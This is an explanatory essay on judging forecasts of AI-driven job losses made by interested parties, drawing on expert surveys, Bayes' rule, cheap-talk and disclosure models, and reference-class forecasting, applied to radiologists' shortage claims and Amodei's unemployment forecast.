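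Leaders of AI companies have motives to exaggerate job losses. A company whose product might replace employees can hope to charge customers more, and attract more investment, than one whose product saves a little time. They also have motives to play the danger down, because alarmed voters may demand taxes or regulation, and alarmed workers may refuse to use the product. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips that AI runs on, rejected Amodei's forecast in June 2025 and said that AI would create many jobs as well as ending some. A warning of mass unemployment could hurt Anthropic, but it also advertises how powerful its product is, so it is not clearly against the company's interest.

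### The employment evidence so far

Karger and colleagues summarise the early research, which is mixed. One American team found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to others. Researchers in Denmark found similar falls among young workers, but these were largely unrelated to whether their employers used AI, so something else may have caused them. A third group found that the overall mix of occupations had barely changed.

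Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses in Roles Exposed to AI* (2026) reports that employment in 18 occupations that the Bureau considers exposed fell by 0.2 per cent between May 2024 and May 2025, while total employment rose by 0.8 per cent. Customer service representatives and some types of secretary and salesperson lost the most jobs. The 18 occupations have about 10 million jobs and would have had about 100,000 more if they had grown at the same rate as total employment, though some of that gap may have nothing to do with AI.

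Unemployment was a little over 4 per cent when Amodei made his forecast. For it to reach even 10 per cent, about 10 million more Americans would have to be out of work. The evidence so far fits a slow start to such a rise, but it also fits the gradual decline in office work that the Bureau has projected for years.

### Economists and AI experts compared

Karger, an economist at the Chicago Fed, and his colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Only about 3 per cent of the experts they contacted completed the survey, although it paid $100 an hour.

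Respondents first estimated how far AI would advance by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the rapid one, it outperforms people at most mental and physical work, and does better than every paralegal and customer service agent. On average, the economists put the chance of slow progress at 39 per cent, moderate progress at 47 and rapid progress at 14. All the groups considered rapid progress the least likely.

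They then forecast economic growth and the labour force participation rate, which is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. That rate was 62.6 per cent in early 2025. The table gives the median forecasts for about 2050.

| Group | Annual growth, overall forecast | Annual growth if AI progress is rapid | Participation, overall forecast | Participation if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
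| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

If AI advanced rapidly, AI experts expected much faster economic growth than economists did, but almost the same fall in workforce participation. Much of the fall would happen anyway as the population ages. Karger and colleagues estimated AI's share of the fall by comparing the economists' forecasts for rapid and slow progress, which differ by 4.2 percentage points, or roughly 10 million people.

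The economists expected white-collar work to stay at 20 or 21 per cent of the labour force through 2050, even if AI progressed so rapidly that machines could do much of that work better than people. Superforecasters expected 16 per cent and AI experts 18. The economists' forecast relied on slow adoption, and many pointed out that electric power and the personal computer took decades to affect productivity. They were not very sure, and their combined answers gave about one chance in seven that labour force participation would be below 45 per cent by 2050 after rapid progress.

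The experts disagreed more about what capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it would arrive. This fits the record of the professions, where even a correct forecast of what a technology could do often left the number of jobs uncertain.

The forecasters may already have been too cautious about AI's capabilities. By November 2026, METR's time horizon for public models had reached 27 hours, more than three working days. METR's tasks are tidier than freelance work, and the scenarios also cover robots and scientific research, where AI may be further behind. But in programming, AI seems to have passed the level the slow scenario set for 2030 about four years early.

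### Where outsiders did better than the professions

| Forecasters | Capability | Adoption | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Labor Statistics | Makes no separate forecast | Implied only, and often too slow | Better than the planning studies and most union warnings, but poor for single occupations |
| Frey and Osborne | Open until about 2033 | No forecast | Poor so far, if read as a jobs forecast |
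| AI experts | Too late, like other specialists | No forecast old enough to check | First check in 2030 |
| Economists | Possibly too cautious | Expect it to be slow | First check in 2030 |
| Heads of AI companies | About right on code in the best-prepared firms | Too fast on code | Main forecasts not yet due |

The Bureau's clearest advantage is that it publishes numbers and then checks them. The pharmacists' conference and the clerical union APEX also gave numbers, but theirs were further from the outcome than the Bureau's usually are. However, the Bureau was as wrong about medical transcriptionists as their own association was, and it was too optimistic about pharmacists.

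Professions were better than outsiders at predicting how a job would change, as with Tessier's transcription editors, or what would slow the software down, as with the radiologists. Frey and Osborne's method could not capture such knowledge because it gave each occupation a single probability. Accountants could have told the workshop why their job was not fully automatable, and there are now far more accountants than in 2013.

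For many occupations, the profession's forecast cannot be fairly compared with the official one because the profession gave no number. For example, the Bureau underestimated growth in translators' jobs between 2008 and 2018 by more than half, but the translators' federation promised only "plenty of work", which was consistent with both the projected and the actual growth.

The forecasts of economists and AI companies can at least be compared with each other. The economists' median forecast for unemployment in 2030 is about 5 per cent, or 6 per cent if AI progress is rapid. Amodei's range starts at 10 per cent. The Bureau's monthly unemployment figures will show which was closer by early 2031.

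## How much weight to give an interested forecast

The unemployment figures that will settle the argument between Amodei and the economists are about four years away. A student choosing a course next autumn and a legislator drafting a retraining bill have to decide now how far to believe a radiologist who says the job is safe, or an AI executive who says many jobs are not. Statisticians, economists and planners of public projects have long had to deal with advisers who gain from being believed, and have developed methods for it.

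### What a statement adds to the odds

Bayes' rule shows how new evidence should change the probability of an event. It combines the prior, which is the probability before the evidence arrives, with estimates of how likely the evidence would be if the event is coming and if it is not.

Suppose an occupation facing a new machine has a 20 per cent chance of shrinking sharply, a little above the historical rate. About 15 per cent of American occupations shrank by at least a quarter per decade between 1999 and 2018. The occupation's association habitually says "we will be fine", in 95 per cent of cases where that is true and 85 per cent where it is not, and otherwise gives a warning. The table applies these figures to 1,000 such occupations.

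| | Association reassures | Association warns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation shrinks sharply | 170 | 30 | 200 |
| Occupation does not | 760 | 40 | 800 |
| Share that shrink | 18% | 43% | 20% |

A reassurance lowers the chance of a sharp fall only from 20 to about 18 per cent, while a warning raises it to about 43 per cent. The warning has a larger effect because its likelihood ratio is higher. This ratio is how many times as probable a statement is if its forecast is true as if it is false. It is 15 ÷ 5, or 3, for the warning and 95 ÷ 85, or about 1.1, for the reassurance.

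A habitual alarmist reverses the pattern. If a union warns of heavy losses in 95 per cent of cases where they are coming and 85 per cent of cases where they are not, its warning raises the chance of such losses only from 20 to 22 per cent. But if the same union says a machine is harmless, the chance falls to about 8 per cent. A statement therefore deserves most weight when it is unusual for whoever makes it.

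Repetition adds little if everyone relies on the same source. Five independent reassurances of this strength would lower the chance from 20 to about 12.5 per cent, but five spokespeople quoting one study would lower it only to 18 per cent.

An association's reassurance can be a bad sign for the occupation, because reporters seldom ask an association about a machine that poses no threat. Suppose that associations issue public reassurances in 80 per cent of the occupations that will shrink sharply but only 40 per cent of the others. A reader who knows only that an association has issued one should then raise the chance that the occupation will shrink sharply from 20 to 33 per cent. A reader whose starting estimate already took the machine into account should not raise it.

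All these percentages are illustrative. Measuring them would require a large sample of occupations, including those where nothing happened, and a record of what each association said beforehand. No such sample exists. The calculation is still useful because it makes the reader ask what the association would have said if the truth were different.

### When talk costs nothing

Economists use the term "cheap talk" for advice whose content does not directly affect the speaker. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a well-informed speaker advising a listener whose decision affects them both, when the two want somewhat different things. *Lecture 4* of an MIT course (Wolitzky, 2024) works through a version that is simple enough to solve by hand and easy to apply to a profession.

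Suppose an occupation's prospects are a number from 0 (it will disappear) to 1 (it is completely secure), with every value equally likely. The association knows this number, but a student must choose how much to commit to the occupation, also on a scale from 0 to 1, without knowing it. She wants her commitment to match the true number. The association wants her commitment to exceed the true number by b, its bias.

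If b is 0.1, the association cannot credibly give exact figures. If students believed its figures, an association that knew the true number was 0.5 would say 0.6. Students would then learn to subtract 0.1, and associations would exaggerate further until the figures no longer conveyed any information.

Vaguer statements can still inform students. Suppose the association says only that prospects are "poor" or "good", depending on whether the true number is below or above t. Students who hear "poor" commit t/2, the middle of the range from 0 to t, and students who hear "good" commit (1 + t)/2, the middle of the range from t to 1. When the true number is exactly t, the association must be indifferent between the two messages, so the commitment it wants, t + b, must lie halfway between t/2 and (1 + t)/2. Solving for t gives ½ − 2b, which is 0.3 when b is 0.1.

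Students therefore commit 0.15 after "poor" and 0.65 after "good". An association that knows the number is 0.25 wants students to commit 0.35. Since 0.15 is closer to 0.35 than 0.65 is, the association admits that prospects are poor, even though it would prefer students to be more hopeful.

The table gives the most informative result for several levels of bias. The last column compares the student's average squared error with what it would be if she heard nothing.

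| Association's bias (b) | Messages that survive | Where the scale divides | Student's remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 and 0.47 | 19% |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.30 | 37% |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.10 | 73% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | No division | 100% |

At a bias of 0.25 or more, the association says "good" whatever it knows, and students learn nothing. At smaller biases, bad news is rarer than good news and more precise. With b at 0.1, "poor" narrows the number to a range 0.3 wide, while "good" leaves a range 0.7 wide. The model gives a reason why the warning in the Bayesian example was worth so much more than the reassurance.

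A small bias does not guarantee that talk is useful, because the model always has another solution, called "babbling". In this solution, students ignore the association, so the association has no reason to choose its words carefully, and students are therefore right to ignore it.

According to Sobel's *Cheap Talk* (2007), talk can convey information only if the speaker would want the listener to act differently when the truth is different. A college that earns fees from every student wants more applicants whatever the job market, so applicants learn nothing about the job market from its encouragement. Working pharmacists lose from a surplus of pharmacists and have reason to discourage students when jobs are scarce, so their word on a shortage should count for more than a college's.

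An adviser with a fixed interest can still give useful information about how options compare. In Wolitzky's example, a seller with two goods earns the same whichever one the buyer chooses, so it has no reason to lie about which is better. Telling the buyer which is better raises the chance of a sale from a half to two-thirds. A translators' association may likewise be believable when it says that legal texts are safer than repetitive ones, even if its claim that there will be plenty of work is not. But if the seller earned slightly more from one good, it might recommend that one even when the other was better.

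*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models in which speakers can withhold evidence but cannot lie about it. Professions' forecasts fall between the two. A spokesperson risks embarrassment by giving a number and a date that turn out to be wrong, but almost none by saying that "the role will change."

### Do rival interested parties bring out the truth?

Students and legislators usually hear from more than one interested party. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) examines the common belief that competition between such parties brings out all the relevant facts, assuming that the listener can verify the information they supply. It finds that competition may be unnecessary if the listener is well informed about the subject and about what each party wants, because such a listener can treat a party's silence as bad news.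 For example, a student who knows that a college collects data on its graduates' jobs but won't publish them can assume that the figures are poor.

Competition is generally not enough for a less sophisticated listener, but it can make up for the listener's lack of knowledge if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. In *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011), the central condition for everything to come out is that, whatever the truth is, at least one party wants people to know it.

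Forecasts about work often go unchecked because the interested parties benefit from the same prediction. Stenographers and supporters of digital recording both gained from the claim that stenographers were in short supply, so neither had a reason to look for evidence against it. The same can happen when an AI company and a union both want legislators to believe that the technology is powerful.

Rivals may also withhold information about themselves. Gentzkow and Kamenica give the example of two drug companies whose products each have a 20 per cent chance of working well for any patient. Half of patients always buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy only if a drug will probably work for them. If both companies publish full results, each sells to 34 per cent of patients. If neither does, each sells to 25 per cent. If only one publishes, it sells to 20 per cent and its silent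 rival sells to 40. Each company therefore sells more by staying silent, whatever the other does, so neither publishes.

The two drug companies would reveal everything if each could test the other's drug. Professions can do some testing of this kind, as radiologists do when they run trials of commercial software. But they cannot test a model that an AI company has not released, and AI companies cannot easily observe the parts of a job that nobody writes down.

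*Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) models parties who can hide evidence but not falsify it. When disclosure is expensive, each party reveals less if it expects others to reveal more, because the others' evidence will probably correct some of the listener's mistaken suspicion of it anyway. Adding a second party can then leave the listener worse off, even if the two have opposing interests. When concealment is expensive, each party reveals more if it expects others to do so. Fines can make concealment expensive, as when American regulators fined Honda $70 million in January 2015 for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims. A law that required employers to report jobs they had replaced with software, and fined them for hiding it, would give competing forecasters better evidence.

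*Efficient Communication in Organizations* (2022) finds that a manager does best by consulting advisers with opposing interests one after another and in public, and that this works even if the advisers might collude. A legislative committee could hear an association and an AI company this way, so that each could answer the other.

### Correcting forecasts by past errors

Promoters of roads and railways also gain from being believed, because a low cost estimate helps a project win approval. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, found that construction costs exceeded forecasts by an average of 45 per cent for rail and 20 per cent for roads, and that accuracy had not improved in 70 years of data. If poor data or methods were the cause, some forecasts should have been too high and others too low, and the errors should have shrunk as methods improved. Flyvbjerg therefore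 blamed both optimism and deliberate misrepresentation, a view he repeated to an editor who asked which of the two it was (Flyvbjerg 2022, *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management*).

His remedy, reference-class forecasting, does not require knowing the motive. The forecaster chooses a set of similar past cases, called the reference class, finds out how they turned out, and places the new project within that range of outcomes. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman was once on a team in Israel that expected to finish writing a school curriculum in 18 to 30 months. When a colleague asked about similar projects, the team's expert realised that about 40 per cent had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team took eight more years.

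For British roads, Flyvbjerg used 172 completed projects to calculate how much planners should add to their estimates. Those who accept an even chance of going over budget should add 15 per cent, and those who want that chance to be no more than one in five should add 32 per cent. For rail the figures are 40 and 57 per cent. In 2004 consultants applied the rail figures to a proposed Edinburgh tram line. Its promoters had estimated about £320 million, including a 25 per cent allowance for surprises and optimism. Adjusting for an 80 per cent chance of staying within budget raised the estimate to £400 million. The city eventually opened a single line, shorter than planned, for £776 million against a budget of £545 million.

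HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026*, the British government's manual for judging spending proposals, requires such adjustments. Public bodies must base them on their own past forecasting errors, or use generic figures if they lack that data. In a worked example from the *Green Book supplementary guidance examples of appraisal calculations*, planners add 66 per cent to the £100 million cost of an unusual engineering project. If they then spend £10 million to prevent a specific problem that would have cost £30 million, they can cut the adjustment from £66 million to £36 million.

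Planners have to justify a smaller adjustment for optimism by removing a particular risk. The *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) warns that lowering an adjustment without objective evidence may bring the optimism back. Professions often ask for this kind of exception when they say their work is different. A profession could justify it by naming the difference, such as a law that requires a licensed adviser to file certain documents, and showing that it is likely to last.

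### Why there is no standard discount for professions

The record does not support a similar figure for professions, such as a rule to cut every association's job forecast by 20 per cent. Errors in road forecasts can all be expressed as a percentage of the budgeted cost, but most associations gave no number to adjust. Those that did measured different things, such as the care patients need or the number of licensed stenographers. Their errors also went in both directions. The pharmacists' conference expected far too much work, while the clerical union APEX expected far too little.

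The sample is also small. Suppose ten professions had made comparable reassurances and five had proved wrong. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the true failure rate would be about 19 to 81 per cent. With 172 cases, as in the British roads sample, and half of them wrong, it would be about 42 to 58 per cent.

Selection makes the problem worse, and collecting more famous cases would not solve it. Suppose 20 of 100 reassurances were wrong, and writers remembered 80 per cent of the wrong ones but only 10 per cent of the right ones. The record would then contain 16 wrong reassurances and 8 right ones, a failure rate of two-thirds when the true rate was a fifth.

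Forecasters in other fields without enough history use data from related fields. According to *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026), no commercial fusion power plant has ever operated, so cost forecasters use figures from nuclear fission, space missions, large scientific facilities and transport projects, although the risks in those fields may not carry over to fusion. Corrections are also least reliable for new technology. HM Treasury's *Supplementary Green Book Guidance* suggests adding 2 to 24 per cent to the cost of a standard building but 10 to 200 per cent for developing new equipment.

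The best reference class for an occupation is probably the Bureau of Labor Statistics' record of how other occupations changed, which includes the dull cases that nobody wrote about. That record can supply the prior for Bayes' rule. The association's statement then shifts that prior by an amount that depends on how informative it is.

Flyvbjerg thought that reference-class forecasting was unlikely to help where forecasters misled people deliberately, because they would not want to use it. He proposed independent reviews and penalties for people who repeatedly mislead. A student is in a better position than a transport ministry, because she can apply the correction herself without the association's cooperation.

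### Questions to ask about a forecast

Since no percentage is available, a reader has to judge each statement separately. It helps to ask first whether the statement is about capability, adoption, employment or job content. Practitioners have usually been more reliable on job content than on employment. The optimism of respondents to the accountants' Rise2040 exercise fits none of these categories, so it deserves almost no weight as a forecast.

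The reader can then ask whether the forecast is a statement against interest, meaning one that would harm the person or body making it if people believed it. Wolitzky notes that a speaker who wants to seem better off can credibly "confess" to being in the worst position, because nobody in a better position would want to make that claim. The audience matters, however, since a warning that puts off recruits may also persuade legislators to protect the profession.

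Actions that require people to give up or risk something are stronger evidence of what they expect than their statements are. Suppose a college charges $100,000 and promises to refund half to any graduate who has no job in the field after a year. If it expects 90 per cent of graduates to find such work, it should expect to refund an average of $5,000 per student, compared with $25,000 if it expects 50 per cent to do so. A college that doubted its own forecast would be much less likely to make the promise. The New York printers' agreement was informative because the union also gave up something valuable. Training choices are evidence too, although a student's decision to enrol may show only that she believed the association. An experienced practitioner's decision to pay for retraining in other work is better evidence.

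Reasons that anyone can check deserve more weight than a bare prediction. "Patients will always want a human" is hard to test, whereas anyone can look up whether Medicare pays for a scan that no physician has read. Readers can also recheck such a reason later and discount the forecast if it no longer holds. If Medicare changed its payment rule, for example, radiologists' reassurances would lose much of their support.

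Agreement between opponents should increase confidence in a forecast only if they would gain from different beliefs and used different evidence. The court reporters' rival forecasts met neither condition.

### Two forecasts that are still open

In 2025, the Neiman Health Policy Institute forecast that the radiologist shortage would last until 2055, and Amodei forecast that AI could push unemployment to 10–20 per cent within five years. The table applies the same questions to both forecasts.

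| Question | Radiologists' shortage until 2055 | Amodei's unemployment forecast |
|---|---|---|
| What kind of forecast is it? | Employment, with AI left out | Employment, which depends on capability and adoption |
| Is it against interest? | Partly, since training more radiologists means more competitors | Partly, since it may invite regulation but also advertises the product |
| Does costly action support it? | Yes for now, since hospitals are hiring | Little that bears on unemployment |
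| Can readers check the reasons? | Yes, every year | Partly |
| Do opponents agree? | Yes, but many of them gain from a shortage too | No |

Hospitals' hiring is the best support for the radiologists' forecast. The Mayo Clinic pays its radiologists' salaries, so it would save money if software could replace them, yet it has kept adding radiologists. Because a hospital can stop hiring within a year, this is good evidence about the next few years but weak evidence about 2055. Companies that sell AI for radiology agree with the radiologists, which adds little, because a shortage of radiologists is also a reason to buy the companies' software.

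Readers can check the forecast by tracking how many scans each radiologist reads, since the institute in effect assumed that this number would stay about the same. Someone who starts training in 2027 can reasonably expect to find a job when she finishes in the early 2030s, but she should give the forecast very little weight for the second half of her career.

Amodei's forecast is hard to score because he said "could". Unemployment of 5 per cent in 2030 would count against him if he meant a 70 per cent chance, but hardly at all if he meant 10 per cent. In the same interview he suggested a small tax on AI companies' revenue to share the gains. The tax would be against Anthropic's interest if it became law, but suggesting it is a much smaller sacrifice than paying it. AI companies are also spending heavily on computing power, but this does not show that they expect mass unemployment, because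 the spending could also pay off if AI made office workers faster without replacing them.

A high unemployment rate would not prove him right either. American unemployment has reached 10 per cent in three periods since 1948: 1982–83, October 2009, and the spring and early summer of 2020. About a fifth of the five-year periods since 1948 included at least one month at or above that rate. Recessions and a pandemic caused the high unemployment in those months. To credit the forecast, a scorer would also need to find that job losses were concentrated in occupations where AI had taken over the work.

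Suppose that the head of an AI company would predict mass unemployment in 60 per cent of cases where it was coming and in 40 per cent of cases where it was not. Amodei's prediction would then have a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and a reader who began with a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause unemployment that high should raise it to about 7 per cent. What AI can now do is a better reason to go higher, because people can test it without relying on Amodei's word and because most forecasters have recently underestimated it. But Amodei overestimated how fast other companies would let AI write their code, which is a reason to expect a later date than his.

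### Is it unfair to discount people for their interests?

Answering a radiologist with "you would say that, you are a radiologist" is ad hominem when she has given reasons that others can check, because it attacks her instead of what she says. Her salary is irrelevant, for example, to whether Medicare requires a physician's reading.

A forecaster's stake in the outcome matters when she asks people to take her word. If she says software will not manage the difficult cases in her profession for 20 years, nobody else can easily check, so listeners have to consider how likely she would be to say it if it were false. Courts treat witnesses in much the same way. A lawyer may ask a witness about a financial stake in the case, and the jury may still believe the testimony.

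Interest also affects which reasons a person gives. In the model by Kartik and colleagues, all the evidence a party discloses is true, but the listener still has to allow for what the party may be hiding. A radiologist may be right about the payment rule but leave out the Swedish trial in which software reduced the number of readings. The fair response is to accept the point about the rule and look for the missing evidence by asking someone with the opposite interest.

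In the Bayesian example, the association's predictable reassurance still slightly lowered the estimated chance of a sharp fall. Treating it as proof of danger just because the association has a stake is as serious a mistake as believing it completely. Forecasts from executives who sell AI, and from critics who have built a reputation on warning about it, should be discounted in the same way.

### What if insiders know most?

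Practitioners can reply that an outsider with no stake may have no idea what the work involves. The cheap-talk model allows a rough comparison. An association that knows its prospects exactly but has a bias of 0.1 leaves a student with 37 per cent of her original error. An honest outsider who knows only whether prospects are in the upper or lower half of the scale leaves her with 25 per cent, so she does better to ask the outsider. If the association's bias falls to 0.05, it leaves her with only 19 per cent, and she does better to ask the association.

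The comparison assumes that the insider knows the answer, but practitioners are more likely to know which tasks are hardest to automate than how many jobs there will be. They are also likely to be more biased about the number of jobs, because their incomes depend on it.

Experts can have more influence when a decision is complex. Aybas and Callander (2024), in *Cheap Talk in Complex Environments*, study decisions with many options and much that is unknown, and find a solution in which the expert gets exactly the outcome she would have chosen herself. That outcome is efficient, meaning that no alternative would help one side without hurting the other, but it favours the expert. A student who asks a profession how to plan an entire career is in a similar position. The student would do better to ask narrower questions, such as which tasks software already does and which ones new recruits still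 learn, and to get a forecast of job numbers from someone who does not need her to join.
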